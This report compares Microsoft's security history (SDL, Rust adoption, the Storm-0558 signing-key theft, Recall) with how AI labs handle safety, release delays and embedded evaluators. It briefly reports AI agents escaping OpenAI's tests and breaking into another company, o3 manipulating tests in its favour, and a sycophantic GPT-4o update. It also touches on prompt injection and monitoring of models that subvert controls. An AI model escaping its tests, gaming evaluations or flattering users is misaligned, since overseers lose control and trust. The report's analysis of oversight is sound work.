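By late 2025, Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, and Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in that code, which it caught before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. The comparison is a little unfair because people have had much longer to search the older code, and one flaw is a very small sample. But even with five flaws, the Rust rate would be about a thousand times lower.

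The near miss also shows why mitigations remain useful. Rust lets programmers switch off some of its checks in blocks marked "unsafe," which make up about 4 percent of Android's Rust code. The flaw was an overflow in a program that reads images. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with areas the program can't access, so the overflow would have caused only a crash.

The effect on speed may interest a lab most. Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in code review than C++ changes, and Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size from overlapping groups of developers, but they may have chosen Rust for jobs that suited it. Microsoft's security pushes, by contrast, delayed one product after another.

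Microsoft has moved more slowly, and C++ still dominates there. In Microsoft's *Using Rust in Windows* (2019), an engineer described an experimental rewrite of one component in Rust. Microsoft reports that it has since begun to rewrite its main encryption library in Rust. In *Towards Rust in Windows Drivers*, Deisinger (2025) described a framework for writing the software that connects Windows to hardware. In a 2026 Rust Foundation post, *Rust Is Tier-1 Language at Microsoft*, the Microsoft engineer Victor Ciura says that Rust is now among the company's best-supported languages and that more than 100 project repositories use its new Rust compiler technology.

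Code written in Rust can still have security flaws. Check Point Research's *Denial of Fuzzing* (2025) describes one in a graphics component that Microsoft built in Rust for the core of Windows. The researchers found it in January 2025 by fuzzing, and Microsoft released a fix in May.

Michael Howard, who helped create the SDL, looked back on nearly 25 years of the process in a 2026 talk summarized in daily.dev's *Keynote*. He called for an urgent move away from C and C++.

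### Old code in new products

A new version of Windows is mostly old code, and a process that improves only new code leaves the old code unchanged until somebody goes back to it. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues examined what this meant for attackers by comparing how long it took people to find the first exploitable vulnerability in a release with how long it then took to find the second. They studied 700 releases of 38 widely used programs, including Windows.

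In 62 percent of the releases, the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second. If flaws had turned up at a constant rate, the figure would have been about 50 percent. Most engineers would expect the first flaw to turn up quickly, because the easy ones are all still there, but the median wait for it was 110 days. Clark and colleagues call this initial period the *honeymoon effect*, and think it lasts until attackers become familiar with the software.

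Old code shortened the time between a new version's release and the discovery of its first vulnerability. That first vulnerability was also present in an earlier version in 77 percent of cases overall, and in 59 percent for closed-source programs such as Windows. Windows Vista was the first Windows to go through the whole Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), yet 61 percent of its vulnerabilities came from earlier versions, and two-fifths of those went back to Windows 2000.

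Clark and colleagues conclude that attackers' familiarity with the code matters more than its quality in this early period. Their data can't quite establish that, because they did not measure quality. But the honeymoon is another reason to be careful with the low counts from Vista's first year, and a lab should be equally careful about an agent that has survived its first few months.

Google seems to have found the opposite, that old code is safer. It attributes this to people gradually finding and fixing the flaws in code that otherwise doesn't change. If a flaw lasts 2.5 years on average, about the figure for Android, the share remaining after *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/2.5), or roughly 14 percent after five years. New code would then have about seven times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. A larger study of open-source software implies a ratio of 3.4.

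The two findings are compatible. If 90 percent of a product is old code with one-fifth as many flaws per line as the new code, the old code still contains 64 percent of the flaws. Google's results suggest that a company in this position can leave most old code in place if it stops adding new flaws and keeps fixing the ones people find.

### Process or architecture

The evidence on memory safety supports those who put architecture first. Fifteen years of mandatory training and review at Microsoft left the share of memory-safety flaws unchanged, while changing the programming language at another company cut it by about three-quarters in six years. The two companies make different products, but the difference in results is very large, and Microsoft's engineers reached the same conclusion from their own data.

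The process was still useful. Microsoft knew that 70 percent of its vulnerabilities had a common cause because the Security Response Center had examined every reported flaw since 2004. Threat modeling might also reveal a component with too many rights, which a new language would not fix. Microsoft requires its Rust code to follow the SDL like any other code. The SDL's failure was that for years Microsoft responded to each batch of similar flaws with better tools and more training, when the pattern was a reason to change the design.

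Miller judged possible remedies by asking whether a remedy covers the whole class of flaw, whether the company can enforce it, whether anyone can verify it is in place, and how much it slows developers down. These are good questions to ask about agents. Training developers to write careful instructions for a model does badly on the first three. A rule in ordinary code, such as the payment service's refusal to pay unverified accounts, does much better.

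There is no equivalent of Rust for preventing prompt injection in agents, so for now a lab has to rely on measures that resemble DEP and ASLR. These measures may help a lab less than they helped Microsoft. A failed guess against ASLR tends to crash the program, which can alert the defender, whereas the only consequence of a failed prompt injection for the attacker is often an unanswered email.

Android's gradual approach would also only partly work for AI agents, because a newly trained model may lack the fixes made to earlier ones. The approach suits the tools, permissions and payment rules around an agent better than the model itself. A developer could build each new connection to a strict standard and replace the old ones over time.

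## Whether the change of culture lasted

Microsoft never dropped the SDL, but in 2024, 22 years after Gates's memo, a US government board concluded that the company had drifted away from the memo's priorities. By then Microsoft had already begun a second overhaul. The failures the board described came mostly from the way Microsoft ran its cloud services and had little to do with the kinds of code the SDL had improved.

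### The 2014 reorganization

In September 2014 Microsoft split up the group that ran Trustworthy Computing. It moved the security staff into the Cloud and Enterprise Division and the privacy staff into the legal department. The company was cutting 18,000 jobs, including an unspecified number in the group, according to *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* (Lemos, 2014).

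Scott Charney, who led the group, defended the change in a post on Microsoft's website. He denied that the company was losing interest in security and added, "I was the architect of these changes." Charney wrote that Microsoft's security processes, created for boxed products that came out every three years, were no longer sufficient. Cloud teams released changes constantly and tested some of them on live systems, and governments were now among the attackers. He still wanted some central tools and oversight, but thought security staff could do more from inside the division that built the cloud. The team kept company-wide responsibility for the SDL and for Operational Security Assurance, a similar program for running online services.

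Some security experts feared that Microsoft was doing that. Christopher Budd, the former Security Response Center employee, who by then worked at the security company Trend Micro, sided with Charney. Budd told Lemos that the separate group dated only from 2008, after most of the important changes. He said the group had been good at showing outsiders that Microsoft cared about security, but embedded staff could influence a design earlier and would avoid the "frustration caused by the security group requesting changes."

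The SDL was partly meant to cause that frustration, by using advisors who did not work for the people who wanted to ship. After the move, Charney's team belonged to the division that built Microsoft's cloud products, so an executive responsible for shipping one of those products could also have the final say in a dispute about it. But Charney was right that the old methods did not suit the cloud, and an intrusion nine years later showed how much they left out.

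### The stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into the mailboxes of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US government body of officials and private experts that examined major security incidents. It attributed the attack to Storm-0558, a group affiliated with the Chinese government.

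When someone signs in to Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, an identity system issues a *token*, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail service checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone who has the key can make tokens for every account it covers without knowing any passwords. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

The key should have stopped working long before 2023, because Microsoft had intended to retire it in March 2021. Companies regularly replace, or *rotate*, their signing keys so that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Microsoft's system for business accounts rotated keys automatically, but in the older system for consumer accounts, employees rotated them by hand, and infrequently. After a major cloud outage linked to this manual work, Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys altogether. It also had no alert for aging keys.

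Even a valid consumer key should not have opened a business mailbox. At customers' request, Microsoft had created one place where their programs could look up the keys for both consumer and business accounts. But the company did not adequately update the code that programs used to tell the two kinds apart, so the mail service accepted business tokens signed with a consumer key. Because of both failures, the hackers could get into almost any Exchange Online account in the world.

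The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. On 15 June the department's security staff noticed unusual access to its mail, and a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi," then set off several alerts. The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium license. The British victims did not have this log, which made it harder for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to check what Microsoft told it.

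Microsoft investigated 46 explanations for the theft of the key, including that the attacker had a quantum computer. In a post on 6 September 2023, it said the most probable explanation was that a system had crashed in 2021 and left a *crash dump*, a snapshot of its memory, which contained the key. Storm-0558 could then have reached the dump through an engineer's account that it had taken over the same year.

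Soon afterward, Microsoft realized it had no evidence of any crash dump containing the key. It told the Board so in November, but did not correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft considered the errors "not material." The Board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft knew the cause would also think it had fixed the vulnerability. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

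### Why the SDL did not cover it

One of the two failures was the kind of mistake the SDL was designed to catch. A good threat model for the shared lookup service would have listed the use of a consumer key to access a business mailbox as a threat, and a tester could have tried it before release.

The old key was a different kind of problem. Microsoft's halt to key rotation in 2021 involved no new code or product release, so there was no occasion for a Final Security Review. Reviewers could examine Windows Server 2003 shortly before it was finished, but a cloud service is never finished, and its security depends on routine jobs such as changing keys, keeping logs and removing old accounts. If someone stops doing one of these jobs, the service can become less secure even though its code has not changed since the review.

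The consumer identity system was also older than the SDL. The Board reports that Microsoft designed it more than 20 years before the review. Windows kept old code too, but each new version gave the security team a reason to look at that code again.

The damage can also be much greater in the cloud. An attacker had to exploit the flaw in idq.dll one server at a time, and each owner could install the patch. One signing key gave access to mailboxes around the world, and only Microsoft could revoke it.

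Outsiders also had less information about the cloud than about Windows. Microsoft had to publish a bulletin for a flaw in Windows because customers needed to install the fix. Cloud providers can fix their own systems, and the Board found that they do not always publish a CVE record when customers don't need to take any action. Someone who judged Microsoft by its bulletins could therefore have seen steady improvement while its cloud became more exposed.

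The limits of the SDL don't fully excuse Microsoft. By 2014 it had a program for the security of online services, and its competitors had dealt with this danger. Google has linked Storm-0558 to the group that broke into its systems in 2009. After that attack, Google began to record the tokens it issued, where it could, so that it could recognize forged ones, and it automated key rotation as far as possible. Amazon's cloud signs each request in a way that authorizes only that action. The Board learned of these measures from the companies, which had an interest in looking good beside Microsoft, but it found that such controls could have blocked or detected the attack on Microsoft.

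Gates's rule would not have settled the decision about the keys either. Microsoft stopped rotating them after an outage, not to add a feature, and the memo gave no instruction for choosing between security and availability.

### The Board's verdict and the Board's end

The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate." Besides the failures above, it cited Microsoft's failure to detect that Storm-0558 had compromised an engineer's laptop before letting the laptop connect to the corporate network. The engineer worked at a company Microsoft had bought in 2020. The Board also mentioned an intrusion Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, in which a group the US government attributes to Russian foreign intelligence got into sensitive corporate email accounts and later into source code.

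The Board quoted Gates's memo at length and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos." It recommended that the chief executive and directors publish a plan with deadlines and hold senior managers to it. It also asked Microsoft to consider giving lower priority to new cloud features until security had improved substantially, which was close to what Gates had ordered in 2002.

The Board's verdict on Microsoft's identity systems is well supported. It interviewed 20 organizations and experts, and Microsoft cooperated fully. The claim that Microsoft drifted is weaker, because it compares the company's recent decisions with what Gates asked for in his 2002 memo, not with how Microsoft's teams behaved when the program was at its strongest. Those teams may never have applied the memo to the identity system as strictly as to Windows. Whether the 2014 reorganization made any difference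 is also unclear. The consumer identity system was already about ten years old by then, and Microsoft didn't stop rotating its keys until 2021.

Microsoft largely accepted the criticism. It told the news site GeekWire that recent events had shown "a need to adopt a new culture of engineering security," but added that no organization is immune to well-resourced attackers.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members, along with those of all its other advisory boards, including one on AI safety and security, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The Board had been investigating how Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks. In February the department's deputy secretary told senators that the department would reconstitute the Board "at the right time," Cybersecurity Dive reported. By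 September nobody had appointed new members, although the executive order that created the Board was still in force, according to *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025) by Jeff Greene, who had helped design the Board and later served on it.

The Board had asked CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to find out every year which of the recommended security practices each large cloud provider had adopted, and to publish the answers along with the name of any company that refused to reply. With its members gone, the Board could not follow up on Microsoft's progress itself.

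### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft announced its second overhaul, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, five months before the Board published its report but three months after the government announced the review. *Microsoft Broadens Secure Software Development Initiative* (Mackie, 2024) describes it as the successor to Trustworthy Computing.

The initiative kept the SDL but changed how it works. Under what Microsoft calls Continuous SDL, the company builds security checks into its engineers' tools, monitors the checks, and enforces them automatically where it can. This is a sensible answer to the problem Charney raised in 2014, because an automatic check can run on every change to a cloud service, however often it changes. Microsoft also planned to automate the rotation of its signing keys by the end of 2024.

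In May 2024, the month after the Board's report came out, chief executive Satya Nadella sent all employees a memo. If they faced a tradeoff between security and another priority, he wrote, "your answer is clear: Do security." This rule is broader than Gates's, which mentioned only features. It would also cover an engineer deciding whether to rotate a key at the risk of another outage.

The new structure combines central control with the embedded staff that Budd had recommended. SecurityWeek reported that a Cybersecurity Governance Council under the company's chief information security officer sets priorities and reviews results, and that each of its deputies oversees an engineering division or a security function. Microsoft said it had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work, four times the number of people who took part in the Windows security push.

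Microsoft also tied its senior leaders' pay to security goals, according to Warren, a reporter at The Verge. It is less clear whether other employees' pay depends on security. Practical 365, a site for administrators of Microsoft products, wrote that pay and performance reviews "are now (supposed to be)" linked to security. The effect of such an incentive depends on its size and on who decides whether a manager has earned it.

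The first overhaul went further in one respect, because Microsoft halted development of its main platforms in 2002 and did not do so for the Secure Future Initiative. Microsoft called the initiative the largest cybersecurity engineering effort in history, a claim Thurrott rejected in *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* because there had been no such halt, though he thought the company was sincere. A halt may also have suited Windows in 2002 better than it would suit a cloud service, which customers keep using while engineers repair it. But without a halt, security work continually has to compete with new features, and most of Microsoft's new features in these years involved AI.

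### Progress by Microsoft's own measure

The initiative has 28 objectives, and several of them match weaknesses that the Board found. Microsoft reported the following progress as of November 2025.

| Weakness in 2023 | Reported progress |
|---|---|
| Poorly protected signing keys | About 95 percent of the machines that sign tokens for business accounts run in a more protected environment |
| Many different pieces of code for checking tokens | Standard code checks more than 94 percent of business-account tokens within Microsoft |
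| No check on whether Microsoft had issued a token | "High coverage for critical tokens," with no percentage |
| Too few logs to trace the theft | 72 percent of services record security events in the standard format |
| Little disclosure of cloud flaws | 53 CVE records since January 2025 for cloud flaws that required nothing of customers |

These measures are relevant, and the last is a real policy change that outsiders can check. But the first figure covers the business system, while the stolen key belonged to the consumer system. The table therefore doesn't directly show how well Microsoft now protects keys like the one Storm-0558 had, which is the most obvious question.

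Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) counts three objectives as met, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. In November 2025, Microsoft had counted five as nearly complete and twelve as making significant progress, so the number finished or nearly finished rose from five to six in eight months. If the initiative still has 28 objectives, the other ten had not made significant progress more than two and a half years after it began.

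Some individual numbers are more impressive. According to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), phishing-resistant sign-in methods now protect 99.97 percent of its combinations of users and devices. The company has removed 1.4 million unused applications and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources, such as storage and databases. More than 99 percent of full-time employees have completed the mandatory training.

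Microsoft measures its own progress. It chose the objectives, decides when each is met, and says they may change as threats and priorities change. Most of the published figures count work done rather than attacks prevented, much like the training rates that Lipner and Howard used as a proxy in 2005. Even a very high percentage can leave attackers a way in, since Storm-0558 entered the corporate network in 2021 through one engineer's laptop.

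Outside assessments are few, and they disagree. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, reported "significant effort by Microsoft to eliminate tech debt," meaning old systems that the company had put off replacing. Greene called the company's changes commendable. Both men served on the Board, so they know the subject unusually well but also have some reason to think the Board's work succeeded. Practical 365 found it hard to tell from the outside whether the initiative was working.

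The security writer Tom Uren gives the harshest verdict. In *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future* (2026), he argues that Microsoft put security first only briefly after the Board's report, and stopped once the government lost interest. Charney had written in 2014 that security was "in our DNA," but Uren cites a 2022 profile in The Information of Charlie Bell, whom Microsoft had hired the year before to run security. The profile reported that long-serving managers resisted Bell's proposals for responding faster to vulnerabilities because they thought his standards were too high.

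Uren's evidence for a retreat is that Microsoft replaced Bell with Hayete Gallot in February 2026. Gallot had run customer experience at Google's cloud business, and Nadella's announcement focused on sales and customer growth. Uren feared that Microsoft now cared more about selling security products than about making its products secure.

This infers a lot from one personnel announcement. Nadella's *Updates in two of our core priorities* (2026) also calls the security work "mission critical" and says that Bell, who moved to a new role in engineering quality, wanted to go back to being an engineer. The initiative continued under Gallot, as the July report shows. Uren's claim about the earlier years is better supported, because the resistance Bell met in 2022 would be surprising if security had become a habit at Microsoft.

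### Recall

The new priorities were tested on 20 May 2024, less than three weeks after Nadella's memo, when Microsoft announced Recall. This Windows feature saved a picture of the user's screen every few seconds so that the user could search for anything that had appeared there. Microsoft planned to release it, switched on by default, on a new line of PCs on 18 June.

Security researchers who tried early versions found that Recall stored the text from these pictures in an unencrypted database. Malicious software running under the user's account could copy the database and obtain a record of nearly everything the person had read or typed, potentially including bank details and private messages.

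On 7 June Microsoft said it would turn Recall off by default, encrypt its database, and require users to prove their presence with a face, fingerprint or PIN before searching. Six days later it withdrew the feature from the launch. It redesigned Recall to keep the data in an isolated part of the system, and did not release it widely until April 2025.

Recall broke the secure-by-default principle that Microsoft had taught its engineers since 2002. A threat model would have listed its database as one of the most valuable things on the computer. Either nobody inside Microsoft raised this before the announcement, or the objection did not prevail. Still, the company delayed a prominent feature of its new PCs by ten months. The episode suggests that by mid-2024 Microsoft would put security ahead of a feature when outsiders pointed out the conflict, but could not yet be relied on to do so unprompted.

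### What survived without a separate group

The parts of the first overhaul that lasted best were those Microsoft had made fixed requirements or built into its tools. After 2014 it still had a mandatory SDL, code scanners, compiler protections and a monthly patch day, known as Patch Tuesday. The compiler protections worked even if an engineer did not care about security, and people would notice if Microsoft skipped a Patch Tuesday.

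Security held up less well where it depended on someone's judgment. Microsoft postponed the replacement of an old identity system, accepted a security risk to avoid another outage, and left a misleading statement uncorrected. None of these decisions broke a rule that a tool could enforce, and apparently nobody with enough authority objected in time.

The comparison is imperfect. Charney's team continued to exist after 2014 inside the cloud division, and whether a separate group would have kept rotating the keys is unknowable. Microsoft's business had also changed, so some of the apparent decay may be a failure to extend good habits to a new kind of product.

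Both problems could affect AI labs. Tests before a model release will probably survive a reorganization, because each release reminds staff to run them. The work most likely to lapse is work that isn't tied to a release, such as replacing the credentials that agents use, checking that filters are still on, and testing old agents against new attacks.

Suppose the invoice agent's payment service rejects several genuine suppliers one weekend, and an engineer turns off the rule against unverified accounts to get the bills paid. The model and code haven't changed, so nothing triggers a new review, and the rule could stay off for years. A safer design would switch the rule back on after a day unless someone outside the team renewed the exception. Microsoft had no comparable limit on its 2021 pause and no alert for old keys.

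An alert would not be enough without someone who has to act on it, as OpenAI found before the Hugging Face attack. So a lab also needs to name a person who can stop a running system, and to keep that job filled when the lab reorganizes.

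## Whether labs will delay releases without outside pressure

An employee with the power to stop a release still needs executives to accept the delay. Microsoft's executives did so in 2002, and people disagree about why. Some think customers demanded better security and will demand it from AI labs too. Others think Microsoft could pause because most of its customers had no practical alternative, whereas a lab that pauses will lose customers to its rivals.

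### Microsoft's market in 2002

No law made Microsoft stop work on Windows. Gates gave commercial reasons for the pause, and Gartner had just told companies hit by the worms to look for another web server. In Computerworld's *Gates pushed change in security culture at Microsoft*, published as he retired in 2008, Gartner's John Pescatore called him "the biggest reason" for the company's security problems before 2001, because Gates believed consumers wanted ease of use more than security. If Pescatore was right, Gates was following the market both before and after the memo, and the worms had changed what customers wanted.

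Microsoft could also afford to stop. In 1999, the judge in the federal antitrust case found that the company supplied at least 95 percent of the operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs, so PC owners who disliked waiting for the next Windows had few alternatives. The $100 million push cost well under 1 percent of Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2002, which was about $28 billion.

Microsoft was much weaker in web servers. In early 2002 Apache, a free competitor, ran about twice as many websites as IIS in surveys by the internet company Netcraft, so customers angry about Code Red could leave. The pressure came largely from a market where Microsoft had to compete, even though much of its money came from one where it hardly did. Windows Server 2003, the first product Microsoft delayed, was sold in the competitive market. That counts against the idea that only a monopolist can pause,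 although few of Microsoft's competitors had a monopoly's profits to fall back on.

The benefit to Microsoft was also slow to arrive. Khalid Kark, an analyst at Forrester Research, told Computerworld that the memo did little at first to change the public's view of Microsoft's business products. Microsoft probably found it harder than it expected to convince buyers that its software had become more secure. A company that relied on those buyers to fund the work might have given up.

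### Why waiting may cost a lab more

A new AI model has a short commercial life. If a model would lead its rivals for six months, a two-month delay uses up a third of that lead. Windows Server 2003 was Microsoft's main server system for almost five years, so two months was about 3 percent of that time. Many business customers can also switch AI models by changing settings in the software that uses them, which is much easier than replacing an operating system.

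Customers still have reason to want safe agents. The owner of the invoice agent loses money when it pays a fraudster, and would prefer an agent that resists such tricks. Microsoft faced similar demand from its customers, and this demand should push labs to work on prompt injection. But the pressure works only if customers can tell which product is safer. The owners of IIS servers could see a new patch almost every week, whereas a company choosing between two agents may not learn which is easier to fool until an attack succeeds.

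Customers demand less security when the harm falls on somebody else. Code Red mostly hit Microsoft's own customers, but the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 broke into another company, and people who pay for ChatGPT could keep using it as before. After a famous incident, customers may punish a lab for harm they did not suffer, but they probably won't do so routinely.

Competition can also improve safety. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Sam Altman soon followed his rival's example and promised the same at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI for acting when nobody was forcing it to, but judges that it delivered less than Altman promised.

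### Models that labs held back, and models they shipped

Labs have delayed or restricted some models without a legal order. In July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's open-weight model for more safety tests, saying the company could not take the weights back once it had published them. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b less than four weeks later. Anthropic went further in April 2026, withholding Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, from general release. It let selected organizations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. The chair of OpenAI's board committee has testified that the committee has delayed models too.

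These delays may have cost the labs relatively little money. The open-weight model was free to download, so OpenAI lost little revenue by waiting a month, and Anthropic could still charge the selected organizations for using Mythos Preview. Labs also have a reason to publicize their delays but not the warnings they overrode, so the known cases probably make them look more cautious than they are.

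OpenAI has admitted to overriding one warning. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that some expert testers had thought the model's behavior seemed slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because its evaluations and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. It began withdrawing the update three days later, and then promised to let such concerns block a release even when the measurements looked good.

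A lab can also avoid warnings by giving testers little time. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini before their release that same month, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favor, and warned that testing before release was not enough to manage the risk. OpenAI denied that it was compromising safety. Microsoft, by contrast, scheduled its Final Security Review early enough to act on what the reviewers found.

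Labs may accept limits on their experiments more easily than delays to their products. According to TechCrunch, Anthropic was cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet in October 2026, after a series of incidents with its agents. That may slow some research, but it doesn't make customers wait.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust." *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, in ABC News, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It denied firing them over safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work requires a high degree of trust.

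The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said the company told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

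Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a product safer, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To judge, outsiders would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches, and OpenAI has not said exactly what the three did.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. The researchers feared that what the company said about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Employees who aren't sure what they may tell an outside evaluator will probably say less.

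Microsoft's security advisors were also employees whom the company could have fired. But they based their objections on written requirements, and appeals left a record, which made it harder to dismiss an objection as one person's bad attitude. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on matters that often require judgment, so its members have fewer written requirements to cite.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, offers some legal protection. It bars labs from punishing staff who handle the most serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over them or the problem. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the protected recipients. Because the law concerns catastrophes, it would also do little for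 a reviewer who refused to approve an agent that sometimes paid fraudsters.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An outside evaluator's career doesn't depend on the lab the way an employee's does. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before release, too late to catch anything like the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks also depend on a company's monitors and procedures, so evaluators need to see those too.

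Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said Anthropic was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

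A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a narrower task. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, using saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. It can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

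| Evaluator | Team | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools and free discussion with staff | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for confidential details to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
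| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | A handful of models and their raw reasoning; selected tests | One report, with nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI can ask for redactions |

Goodfire's work is different because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models to help those researchers find and fix problems in training, and will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

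Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. If Transluce found similar behavior in such a model, the restriction would prevent it from publishing the result. It could still give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can halt a release, and raise disagreements there directly, without going through the executives who want to release the model. Transluce also takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot.

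Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, although it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that evaluators could ask to speak to staff it had not already approved, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

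*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Software companies reasonably ask for the same thing when researchers find vulnerabilities, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. That reason is weaker when an evaluator finds that a company ignored its own alerts, because nobody outside can exploit that finding and a delay mainly protects the company's reputation.

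Anthropic's stated terms look better, but a November report shows how much even a cooperative lab may withhold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had described three weeks earlier. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster.

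METR still gave readers information that Anthropic had not. In August the company had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, thought this more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was accurate but easy to misread, and only someone who had seen the private figures could have noticed the problem.

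Gyges doubts that METR can be a real check on Anthropic. Before the October terms came out, Gyges argued that METR had too few staff, that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had, and that METR's staff were too close to Anthropic's. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Similar ties might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

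METR's willingness to correct Anthropic's wording is some evidence of independence. But Gyges is right about METR's limited authority. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. A bank can't send those examiners away, and their agency can order it to change. METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and it can publish what it finds but can't order changes.

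### Deadlines, lawsuits and inquiries

The US government has so far relied mainly on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The administration has since set deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

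The Accord helps with racing because its terms and deadline are the same for the main American competitors. A safety team costs each company money, but it puts none at a disadvantage to the other five. Delaying a release is harder to agree on than a measure like hiring an auditor, which a company can do while still releasing its next model on schedule.

Courts can make labs pay for harm after it happens. On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). If California wins, labs will have to count harm to outsiders among their own costs, which their customers don't make them do. But a judgment could take years, and a lab deciding whether to ship next month may give it little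 weight.

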